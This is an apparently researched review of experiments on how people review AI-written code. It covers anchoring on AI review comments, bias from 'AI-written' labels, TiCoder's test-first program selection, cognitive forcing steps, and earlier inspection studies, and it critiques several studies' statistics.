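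Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before reading the AI's comments, but they didn't test this order. It would keep the AI's opinion of the code from influencing the inspection, but the code itself could still influence reviewers who read it without having decided what it should do.

### Better AI reviewers

AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. In July 2026, the top five comments from the best AI reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. In February, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.7%.

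Anchoring on an AI's comments therefore does less harm when they list most of the bugs than when they list 42% of the problems, and a reviewer who relies on the more complete list may do better than someone working alone. But Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on bugs that depend on distant parts of the program, and on private company code. A person who knows the project could add the most in these cases, if they look beyond the AI's comments. The AI reviewers were also sometimes misled by the description of a change, much as a human reviewer might be.

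*PROBE* (2026) gives further evidence that AI and people notice different bugs. Coding agents searched whole projects, and the best setup found only 20.8% of the bugs the projects' maintainers had fixed. Most of the agents' other findings were real bugs, but the agents reported local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, more often than maintainers fixed them. Yang and colleagues' AI reviewers each examined a single change, so the low figure doesn't contradict their results. The findings suggest that a person who looks only where an AI points may fix real bugs but miss the ones that matter most to the project.

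In everyday work, developers seem far less willing to follow an AI's comments than they were in the experiment. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined GitHub projects and found that 60% of valid comments from people led to a code change, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. The two results measure different decisions. Keeping a comment in a draft review takes no effort, while acting on one means rewriting code, so the experiment's 89% is a poor guide to how often developers do what an AI suggests.

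AI output can take up reviewers' attention even when it is meant for someone else. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how engineers at Meta tested a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested fix for the code's author. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them too. The delay disappeared after the team hid the fixes until reviewers clicked to see them.

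None of these later studies used a stronger model to repeat the 2024 comparison, so nobody knows whether developers in late 2026 would search more or less widely after reading an AI's review. They might rely more on a reviewer that is usually right, or they might have learned where it tends to fail.

### Code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and changed only what reviewers believed about its author. The 32 participants, software practitioners from 20 organizations, each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device recorded their eye movements. People had written all the code before AI assistants became common, and the researchers had added faults and examples of poor style. In two of the four files, they labeled one or two passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the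 prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

People looked at a six-line passage for about 5 seconds (33%) longer when it was labeled, and at a 25-line passage for about 15 seconds (60%) longer. The label made little difference for very short or simple passages. But the jumps between the points where their eyes rested stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on labeled code without examining it more thoroughly.

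Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness. Rereading a line may reveal a fault without changing the length of the jumps. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more bugs. They told their own participants in advance that nobody would assess their performance, and did not count how many of the planted faults the participants found, so the label's effect on the detection rate is unknown.

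Suspicion of AI may not fully explain the extra time, because the labeled passages were also highlighted on the screen and the prompt gave people something to compare with the code. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt, and seven of these treated it at least partly as a requirement for the code. They looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, and one participant asked whether the author had intended the difference between the two. This resembles expectations-first review, because the standard comes from outside the code. But the reviewers hadn't written the standard, and they could see the code while they interpreted it.

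Twelve people said they looked for different things in labeled code, depending on which mistakes they expected an AI to make. One test manager trusted AI's logic more than a person's and focused on code quality. Expectations about the author can thus distract a reviewer from wrong results, which are easier to find when the reviewer has an expectation of what the code should do.

In a much larger experiment, reviewers rated code and its author about the same, and left about as many comments, whether or not they were told the author had used AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. A short message with each piece gave the author's rank and said whether the author had used AI. Engineers rated both the code and its author higher when the message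 said the author was senior, so they did judge identical code partly by who had supposedly written it.

Familiarity may explain why the AI label made no difference, since 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but only reviewers who hadn't adopted AI showed this bias. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, and the researchers didn't check whether they had noticed it.

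Three of the four pieces of code contained a total of eight planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on these pieces, which suggests that they missed every bug or didn't bother to report any. Butler and colleagues therefore began requiring at least one comment per review partway through the experiment. They analyzed ratings and the number of comments, but not whether the comments identified the bugs.

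### Choosing between two AI-written patches

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that learning an AI wrote a piece of code makes people less likely to accept it, which would not happen if they simply deferred to machines. The experiment involved 111 master's students and 14 professionals. The analysis covers 93 of these 125 people. The others were excluded mainly because they withheld permission to use their answers or failed attention checks.

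Each participant saw four real security flaws in open-source Java programs. One allowed a malicious ZIP archive to place files outside the intended folder. For each flaw, participants compared two patches, small code changes meant to fix it, and chose the better one. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choice. In fact, GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. The researchers attributed the patch the participant had chosen to a person half of the time and to an AI the other half.

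People switched away from their chosen patch in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when told that an AI had written it, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when told that a person had. The 6% roughly indicates how often people change their minds for other reasons, so the difference of about 11 percentage points suggests that the AI label caused a switch in roughly one case in nine. Some participants admitted they trusted people more, and one said it was unclear how well anyone had instructed the AI.

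Students accounted for nearly all of the difference. They switched in 19% of cases when the researchers attributed their choice to an AI and in 6% when the researchers attributed it to a person. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label. Professional experience may make people less sensitive to labels, but 28 cases are too few to rule out an effect as large as the one among students.

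These results complicate the idea that people accept AI-written code too readily, but they don't refute it, because participants still kept 83% of the patches they believed an AI had written. A person can distrust AI in general but still accept a particular piece of its code after judging it to be good. Participants also made and explained their choice before they learned who had supposedly written the patches. A developer who has just given a task to an agent knows the source from the start, and may read the code differently as a result.

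Distrust of this kind doesn't protect against faults either. Both patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that each fixed the flaw without changing other behavior. People who switched therefore exchanged one acceptable AI-written patch for another. Their decisions show how much the label mattered to them, but not whether they could have recognized a faulty patch.

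### How many faults reviewers catch

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how many known faults developers find when they review changes written by a coding agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias in reviewing AI-written changes as a subject that still needs controlled studies. There is therefore no good estimate of how often reviewers accept wrong AI-written code, which is a different measure from how often developers submit insecure code when they program with an assistant.

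The closest figure to the share of wrong AI-written code that reviewers catch is the 50% from Tufano and colleagues. Without the complete list, developers found every planted problem in only 12 of 48 reviews. But the 50% doesn't measure that share, because people had written the code and most of the planted problems didn't affect its results. It also depends on which problems the researchers chose, and they deliberately avoided any that would be very easy to find.

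*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) examined how 917 students in an introductory course repaired faulty AI-written code. The students described small C programs to an AI, which then wrote them. When the AI's program was correct, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. Students could run the code against tests written by someone else and see which ones failed. They edited the code directly more often after a planted bug than after a failure that arose from their own prompt, and their next attempt succeeded more often. The study doesn't show how many students would have noticed the bugs without the tests, or how many could have written such tests themselves.

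To measure how often reviewers accept wrong code, an experiment needs to include some AI-written changes known to be wrong and some known to be correct, and record which ones each reviewer approves. Iannone and colleagues propose giving some people a plausible but incorrect patch as a starting point, then checking whether its errors remain in their fix. This would directly test whether people anchor on wrong code, but not whether writing expectations first reduces that anchoring.

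That requires a comparison missing from all these experiments. The same reviewers should write down what the code should do before opening some changes, and spend the same amount of time just reading the task description before opening others. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra time or from knowing the task better, and not from writing expectations. The faults should include misunderstandings of the task that agents produced on their own, because planted slips may be easier or harder to anticipate. Most faults should also affect what the program does, which makes the problems planted in 2024 a poor choice, since about 70% of them concerned structure or documentation.

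Such an experiment would also have to be larger than the one in 2024. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the faults without written expectations and 60% with them. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 385 opportunities to find a fault in each condition. With four faults per review, that is about 96 reviews per condition, four times as many as Tufano and colleagues had. The actual number would depend on how much the reviewers and the faults vary.

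## Experiments in which people judged tests before seeing code

The experiment that comes closest to testing expectations-first review used TiCoder, the research system that asks about tests before showing any code. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked programmers to pick the correct AI-written program from several, with and without TiCoder's questions. Those who approved or rejected tests first were right about twice as often. But TiCoder changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from deciding what the code should do before reading it.

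### How TiCoder chooses its questions

The user describes a function in a sentence or two. Out of the user's view, a model drafts many candidate programs and, separately, many candidate tests. The prompt for the tests has a placeholder instead of code, so faulty code can't bias the tests' expected results, although the same model writes both.

TiCoder then runs every test on every program and looks for the test that best splits the programs. Each test gets a score:

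score = smaller group ÷ larger group

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and the programs that fail it. The score is 1 when the test divides the programs in half, so either answer from the user rules out half of them. The score is 0 when all the programs agree, so the answer would remove none or all of them. Programs that crash on the test don't count toward either group.

One of the paper's examples is a function that should return true if a text contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The person wants exactly two sequences, as in `aa_bb`, but the description would also fit `aa_bb_cc`. Here is a simplified version with three programs:

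| Proposed test | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 (correct) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Hello_world` returns true | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb_cc` returns true | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb` returns true | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

Asking the user about the last test wouldn't help TiCoder choose between the programs, even though the test is correct. The other two tests are wrong, but the user's answers to them can rule out programs. For example, if TiCoder asks whether `aa_bb_cc` should return true and the user says no, it drops programs 1 and 2 and keeps the correct one.

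In the approval version, the user says whether the test should pass, whether it should fail, or whether its input is one the function needn't handle. In the other version, the user supplies the right result when the proposed one is wrong, and TiCoder drops every program that returns anything else. After a few questions, TiCoder shows the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the model's tests each one passes, along with the tests the user approved.

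Before the user answers, program 1 passes all three tests and ranks first, while the correct program passes only one and ranks last. The user's answer matters because the model's wrong tests contain the same mistakes as its wrong programs, so counting passes alone ranks those programs too high.

A high-scoring test doesn't always make a useful question. For one function that takes a list of numbers, the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 0.73. But the reference program also crashed on an empty list, so the correct answer was that the function needn't handle one, and TiCoder removed no candidates.

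### The experiment with 15 programmers

Six of the 15 participants worked in industry and nine at universities. Each did three short Python tasks: recognizing two lowercase sequences joined by one underscore, finding the smallest missing number in a sorted list, and finding the largest product of an increasing run of neighboring numbers. Each task came with one correct program and four containing mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say which program, if any, was correct, and could run the code.

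Each participant used three tools, one per task, and the researchers varied which tool went with which task. With the first tool, participants saw all five programs immediately. With the approval tool, they judged two AI-written tests before seeing the programs that remained. The third tool showed them the inputs from those two tests and asked for the expected results.

| | No tests | Approving or rejecting tests | Supplying expected results |
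|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The gain from approving tests was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the gain from supplying results was not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the mental load people reported (p = 0.007 for approving and 0.012 for supplying). The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, so there is no sign that answering the questions made the task take longer.

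Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the tests gave people something concrete to think about. Participants without tests found it hard to ask what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they had made up an example, whereas those with tests could point to one. The mistakes of participants without tests fit this explanation. On the underscore task, three of them chose the wrong program. One had run none of the code, and the other two had written their own tests, none of which exposed the fault.

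The averages of 0.84 and 0.64 can't come from 15 people who are each right or wrong. Twelve correct answers would give 0.80 and thirteen would give 0.87. The averages would fit if people completed 13 sessions with the approval tool and 17 with the other, and if the decimals were cut off instead of rounded, since 11 of 13 is 0.846 and 11 of 17 is 0.647. The same group sizes also reproduce other averages that 15 sessions could not, such as the approval group's stress rating of 3.84, which matches 50 ÷ 13. The total would still be 45 sessions, as expected for 15 people with three tasks each.

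The paper describes a design in which people used each tool equally often. If the inferred counts are right, either two people used the third tool instead of the approval tool or somebody recorded their sessions under the wrong tool. This barely changes the averages, but they come from very few people. The comparison is between 6 correct judgments in 15 sessions and 11 in 13. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is only a rough check because the test ignores that the same people used all three tools, but it suggests that the evidence is weaker than "p = 0.001" implies.

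### How much a shorter list could explain

People who judged the tests correctly then had only three or four programs to choose from, because TiCoder had removed one or two wrong ones. Even a random guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer programs, and a simple model can roughly estimate how large this effect could be.

Suppose that some people recognize the correct program and everyone else guesses evenly among the options. With five options and 40% correct answers, the share who recognize it must be 25%, because the other 75% would guess right one time in five:

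0.25 + 0.75 × 1/5 = 0.40

The same people would be right 50% of the time with three options and 44% with four. If they saw three and a half options on average, they would be right about 46% of the time, far below the 84% for people who approved tests. Counting "none of these is correct" as another option lowers that estimate to 44%.

The model doesn't account for people being drawn to particular mistakes. If TiCoder happened to remove the most convincing wrong programs, removal alone could explain much more of the gain. The three people who failed the underscore task without tests all chose different programs, which is a little evidence against this. The model also leaves out the extra attention people can give each program when there are fewer to read.

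The conditions also differed in that people with TiCoder kept the two tests in view and could run them on the remaining programs, while people without it had to invent their own. The tests were unusually helpful, because the researchers chose tasks and tests so that each test would expose one or two of the faulty programs. Everyone read the task description before seeing any code, so even the comparison group had some expectations.

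Researchers could isolate the effect of judging tests first by giving everyone the same tests and the same five programs, removing none of the programs, and varying only whether people judged the tests before or after seeing the code. They would also need another group to write its own expectations, since TiCoder's users judged cases that an AI had chosen.

Picking one of five programs also differs from deciding whether to accept a single change. When five programs behave differently, it is obvious that some are wrong. A reviewer looking at one diff has no such warning, so the questions might help more. They might also help less, because real changes are longer and two tests would cover less of them.

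### When people supply the wrong answer

Supplying an expected result is closer to expectations-first review than approving one is, but some participants found it hard. According to the description of the missing-number task, the count started from 0, so the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6 was 0. Half of the people who had to supply the result answered 3, while everyone who saw the proposed answer of 0 correctly approved it.

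The proposed answer may have reminded people of a detail in the description. Fakhoury and colleagues raise the possibility that people instead accepted it because it looked plausible. If so, they might have approved 3 just as readily. The underscore task gives some evidence against this, because both of its proposed answers were wrong and everyone using the approval tool rejected them. But one of these, that `Hello_world` should return true, was easy to reject because the description asks for lowercase letters.

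In TiCoder, a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, because it removes the correct program from the list. By the inferred counts, six people failed with the version that prompted for expected results. Wrong answers probably caused four of these failures, three on the missing-number task and one on the underscore task. The other two people supplied correct results on the product task but then chose a faulty program.

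A reviewer who writes the same wrong expectation has a better chance of correcting it. The test fails, and seeing that the code returned 0 where the test expected 3 gives the reviewer a reason to reread the task. TiCoder's user never sees the disagreement because the tool has discarded the program that would have revealed it. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to skip a question when they are unsure.

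### Results with a simulated user

The paper's much larger gains in accuracy come from a separate experiment without people. It used reference solutions to answer TiCoder's questions on 427 problems from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, two collections of short Python exercises. Seven models each generated 100 programs and 50 tests per problem.

On MBPP, GPT-4-turbo was the most accurate model before any questions, at 70%. With TiCoder, its top-ranked program was right 81% of the time after one question about whether a test should pass, and 83% after five. Weaker models gained more. On HumanEval, code-davinci-002 rose from 30% to 85% after five questions when the simulated user supplied results. The paper's summary gives an average gain of about 46 percentage points for supplying results, but the published figures for the seven models give an average of about 34.

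In the simulation, supplying results always worked better than approving tests, but in the experiment with people it worked somewhat worse. The simulated user never makes a mistake, so a fuller answer can only help. The simulation's results are therefore an upper limit on what TiCoder could do with these models and problems.

The researchers also tried putting reference tests in the prompt, as instructions instead of as a filter. GPT-4-32k was right on 67% of the MBPP problems with no tests, 78% with one test in the prompt and 81% with all of them. TiCoder reached 82% with one question. This comparison favors TiCoder, because it could select from 100 programs while prompting allowed only one attempt. The results do show that a model's code may fail tests included in its prompt, so somebody still has to run them.

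All of these models are years out of date, and current models make fewer simple mistakes, so the gains don't predict how much the same questions would improve a current model's code.

### Settling decisions before an agent starts

Two newer projects move the questions from single functions toward how people work with agents. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature before an agent writes it. For a website that manages conference submissions, it might ask, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The programmer can say yes and add that authors' identities should be hidden from reviewers too. Aporia saves each decision in an editable list and writes tests for it. The agent then writes the code and runs the tests.

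Fourteen programmers added features to an existing program, using both Aporia and an ordinary agent that proposes a written plan. They understood the finished code's behavior more accurately when they used Aporia. A reviewer who is mistaken about what the code does will have trouble judging it. But a reviewer can also know that a page shows authors' names and still not realize that it shouldn't.

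Participants rarely read the tests, so they committed to their short answers rather than to the tests themselves. If the agent mistranslated an answer into a test, the error could go unnoticed. Complete tests had overwhelmed people in pilot sessions, so Kasibatla and colleagues replaced them with one-line summaries that users could expand. They also learned to show five questions at a time, because a long list put people off and a very short one left them waiting.

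Aporia's questions can remind a person of a choice they would otherwise leave to the agent. But the AI picks the questions, as it does in TiCoder, so Aporia also lets people add their own decisions.

*Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, January 2026) describes a planned experiment that may add evidence about how people shape specifications and tests. It is a registered report, so reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected data. Each participant starts with a structured specification of one medium-difficulty programming problem, from which a model generates tests. The participant asks for explanations, deletes tests or has the model redo them before the model writes the function. The software records every step.

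No results appear to have been published yet. Slides that Rosa and colleagues presented in March still describe the study as a design. The results won't show whether this order is better than another, because every participant follows the same one. They could show how much people change AI-written tests, and whether those who change more end up with better code. The plan counts a function as successful when it passes every test in the suite, but participants can delete tests, so a high success rate could partly reflect deleted tests.

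### Forcing people to think before they accept an answer

Research on other decisions comes closer to isolating the effect of thinking first. Doctors have long used cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make a person stop and think, such as checklists and pauses during diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether such steps also make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI.

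The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave good advice on three quarters of the questions. On the rest, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing another one. Some people saw its advice at once, with an explanation and in some cases a warning that the AI was uncertain. Others had to either answer before seeing the advice, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

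| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions where the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw it at once chose correctly 8% of the time, while people without AI got the same questions right about half of the time. Forcing steps made up a little less than half of the difference. Explanations evidently didn't protect people from wrong advice, although many designers had hoped they would.

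Forcing steps did not improve the overall score. The last row of the table (calculated from the other two) suggests that this was because people also made slightly less use of good advice. The radiology study described earlier found the same pattern among people who recorded an answer first. If these rates applied elsewhere, forcing steps would raise the total score only when the AI was wrong on more than about a fifth of the questions. That threshold is very rough because it depends on a five-point difference with a wide margin of error. It also weights all mistakes equally. Accepting a security flaw can do far more harm than spending ten minutes questioning sound code, so a reviewer might reasonably use forcing steps even if they leave the total score unchanged.

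Only one of the three forcing steps, answering first, resembles expectations-first review. The published averages combine all three, so the table doesn't show whether answering first did better or worse than making people wait.

Forcing steps also have drawbacks that the scores don't measure. Jarmak notes that participants liked the most effective designs least, and that the steps mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. In a company, experienced reviewers might learn to type something meaningless to get past the step. Jarmak therefore recommends saving such steps for consequential decisions and asking for specific evidence. For example, "Which users should be denied access, and which test confirms it?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Have you reviewed this?"

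A newer experiment tested the effect of asking people questions after they had seen the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. For each task, an AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans contained a planted error. People first rated whether the work was ready to use. Some then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to imagine what would happen if an important step failed or changed, some did both, and a comparison group did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and described any problems.

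People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who imagined changes accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one on this measure. Neither group differed significantly from people who had answered no questions, so the result does not show that either kind of question worked better than none. Looking for assumptions did not significantly increase overall mental load.

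A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this result. It estimates that people who looked for assumptions judged the work correctly 33% of the time, compared with 52% for the comparison group. It ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order from the simpler analysis, and it also reverses the finding about which tasks were harder. This suggests that somebody may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the second analysis. If so, the adjusted figures would support looking for assumptions. Without a correction from Ghosh and colleagues, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

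Neither experiment closely resembles code review. Choosing an ingredient takes seconds and has one right answer, while a program may have hundreds of behaviors to check. Participants who answered first could check the AI's advice only against their own opinion, whereas a reviewer who has written a test can run it on the code. Committing to an answer first could therefore be more useful in programming than in choosing food, if the test covers the faulty behavior.

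Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment closer to programming, in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared ways of keeping novice programmers engaged with AI-generated code. The most effective method led the novices through the reasoning step by step before revealing the solution. That experiment was about learning, but professional reviewers have to find faults in code whose purpose they may already understand.

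## Experiments on tests and inspection from before AI assistants

Long before AI assistants existed, researchers varied whether reviewers saw the tests or the code first, and asked inspectors to write their own tests. People wrote the code in these experiments, but reviewing it was much like checking an agent's work, because the reviewers had to find faults in a program they hadn't written. Several experiments also counted how many known faults participants found, which recent studies of AI-written code rarely do.

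### Reading the author's tests first

Some reviewers open the tests in a change before the production code, because tests show what the code is supposed to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) studied this habit with 92 developers, 77 of whom had at least two years of professional experience. Each person reviewed one or two changes to a small open-source Java program. The researchers had planted faults in both the production code and the tests. Some were bugs, such as a wrong boundary check. Others were maintainability problems, such as a misleading name, that made the code harder to change but didn't affect its results.

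Participants saw the tests first, the production code first, or the production code alone. Those who had both could switch between them as often as they liked.

| | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
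| Maintainability problems found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

The experiment in the first row is the most relevant to expectations-first review. Reading the tests first didn't help people find bugs in the production code, and people who never saw the tests did about as well. The differences were not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

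The order did affect what else people found. Those who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but fewer than half as many maintainability problems in the production code. Both differences were significant, even after the researchers adjusted for experience, reviewing time and which change people had reviewed. The differences in time were not significant. The most likely explanation is that people had limited attention and gave more of it to whatever they saw first.

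The percentages may all be too low. The paper reports 154 completed reviews, but its breakdown by condition adds up to about 180, or nearly two per participant. If the extra reviews were never finished, they would lower all the averages without necessarily favoring either order.

These reviewers read the author's tests instead of writing their own. A test can show what the author intended, but a reviewer who treats it as the standard also accepts the author's mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who work out the correct results themselves. In the TiCoder experiment, people who judged proposed tests before seeing any code chose the correct program about twice as often, but the tool had also removed some of the wrong programs.

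Spadini and colleagues also surveyed 103 other developers. Of these, 18% always or almost always started a review with the tests, while 40% never or almost never did. One respondent preferred to read the production code first and "form my own opinion of what should be tested" before looking at the tests. Reading in that order protects a reviewer from repeating gaps in the author's tests, but not from mistakes in the author's code, because the reviewer's opinion comes from that code.

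Fifteen respondents said they followed the order their review tool listed the files in. Most tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name can determine how soon a reviewer reaches it.

### How a file's position affects what people find

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) tested whether the order of files matters in code review. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short Java files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. None of the participants knew in advance that the change contained planted bugs.

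One bug was in a function that calculated discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels 3 and 4. When the file with this bug came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.011).

The other bug affected shipping costs. The programmer had left out a "break", the instruction that stops Java from continuing into the next case in a list. As a result, the program calculated the cost for the United Kingdom correctly and then doubled it. Of the people who saw this file first, 52% found the bug, compared with 43% of those who saw it last. This smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

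Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. Reviewers may therefore not notice that their attention has dropped.

Everyday reviews show a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues studied pull requests (proposed code changes) from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Files near the top of the list received more comments than those near the bottom, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of each file's changes and whether it contained tests. Comments are only a rough measure of how many faults reviewers find, but the experiment makes it more likely that reviewers miss more in later files.

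This is good evidence that the order of files can affect detection, but it doesn't address whether forming expectations before reading them does. It also suggests a benefit of written tests unrelated to anchoring. A reviewer's attention may fade by the fifth file, but a test that a level-2 customer gets 10% off will fail on the faulty code wherever the file appears in the list. Somebody still has to think of testing level 2, which is easier with the documentation in view because it names that level as a boundary.

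### Inspectors who wrote tests

An experiment from 2010 comes closer to expectations-first review because some of its inspectors wrote their own tests. In *Investigating the Temporal Behavior of Defect Detection in Software Inspection*, Winkler, Biffl and Faderl gave 41 master's students the requirements, design and roughly 1,400 lines of code for a taxi management system. The material contained 60 planted defects and included 24 use cases, which describe what people need to do with the system.

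Some students inspected the material by working through the use cases in order of importance. Others did this and also wrote test cases. Everyone took part in two sessions, one for each half of the system, and the group sizes suggest that students switched methods in between. Each session took about four and a half hours with either method.

The students who only inspected scored 18.9 on the researchers' measure of effectiveness, which is based on the share of important defects found. Those who also wrote tests scored 16.9, and the difference was not significant. Spadini and colleagues report neither large gains nor large losses. Writing tests took time that students could have spent looking for defects, but those who wrote them found nearly as many defects and also produced a set of tests.

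The two sessions gave partly contradictory results. In the first session, the groups did not differ significantly during the first half hour. Students who only inspected found defects fastest in their first hour, while those who also wrote tests were fastest in their second. In the second session, students who wrote tests found defects faster than the others during the first two hours. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the test writers may have changed their approach for the second session, looking for defects before writing tests instead of doing both at once.

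Writing tests may have reduced false alarms, which are reports of defects that don't exist. In the second session, students who wrote tests made fewer false reports as time went on, while those who only inspected made more for the first two and a half hours. Winkler and colleagues think that working out how to test the system helped students judge what was really a defect, but they say the result needs further checking. Fewer false alarms would help in code review, where a false alarm can lead someone to change correct code.

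Winkler and colleagues' claims of statistical significance also need some caution. The test writers took longer to report their first real defect, at 17.6 minutes against 12.2 in the first session and 17.4 against 15.4 in the second, and the paper calls both differences significant. However, its published averages and spreads give p-values of roughly 0.11 and 0.55 in a t-test, a standard method for comparing two averages. A different test might give a different answer, but the two-minute gap in the second session is small when individual times varied by about ten minutes.

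This experiment is hard to apply to expectations-first review, mainly because students had the design and code in front of them while they wrote their tests. It shows roughly how much effort it takes to write tests during an inspection, but not whether writing them before seeing the code prevents anchoring.

### Reading as a tester

In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the role of someone who will use the document, such as a designer, user or tester. Each must produce something from that point of view. The tester, for example, drafts test cases.

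*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* reports experiments from the 1990s in which software developers from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center checked requirements documents, not code. Developers reading as testers had to make up tests for every requirement and answer five questions as they went. These included whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result, and whether a programmer might interpret the requirement differently and how that would affect the test. Such questions could expose the ambiguity in a requirement like "remove duplicates" before anyone writes a program.

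The experiment had a pilot with 12 people and a second run with 14. Everyone first used their usual method, then learned perspective-based reading and used it two days later on different documents. Some documents described NASA flight software, and others described familiar systems such as a cash machine. The researchers calculated team results by combining the defects that three people had found separately.

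| Documents | One reader: usual method | One reader: perspective-based | Three readers: usual method | Three readers: perspective-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar systems, pilot | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| NASA software, pilot | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| Familiar systems, second run | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| NASA software, second run | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

Both team improvements were significant at the 0.05 level in the second run, but neither was significant in the pilot. For individuals, only the improvement on familiar systems in the second run was significant. Practice may explain some of the gains, because everyone used perspective-based reading last. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who learned the new method first might have kept using it when they were supposed to use the old one.

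The roles were also meant to help teams by making their members notice different defects. In the second run, three readers using their usual method on the documents about familiar systems would together have found about 57% of the defects if their misses had been independent. They actually found 48%. With the roles, the corresponding figures were 69% and 62%. The gap narrowed slightly, from 9 points to 6 or 7, so much of the improvement seems to have come from individuals finding more defects, not from less overlap in what they found. The calculation is rough because it treats all readers as equally skilled.

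For *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) trained 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. The developers inspected C programs of 375 to 915 lines, once with a 27-question checklist and once with perspective-based reading. About half used the checklist first. In perspective-based reading, one member of each two-person team acted as a tester, who drafted test cases for each function, worked through the code by hand with those inputs, and compared the results with the specification. The other member wrote a description of what each function did and compared that with the specification.

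The tester could use the code to choose inputs, but judged the results against the specification. The experiments with language models also supported using the code for inputs and the specification for judging results.

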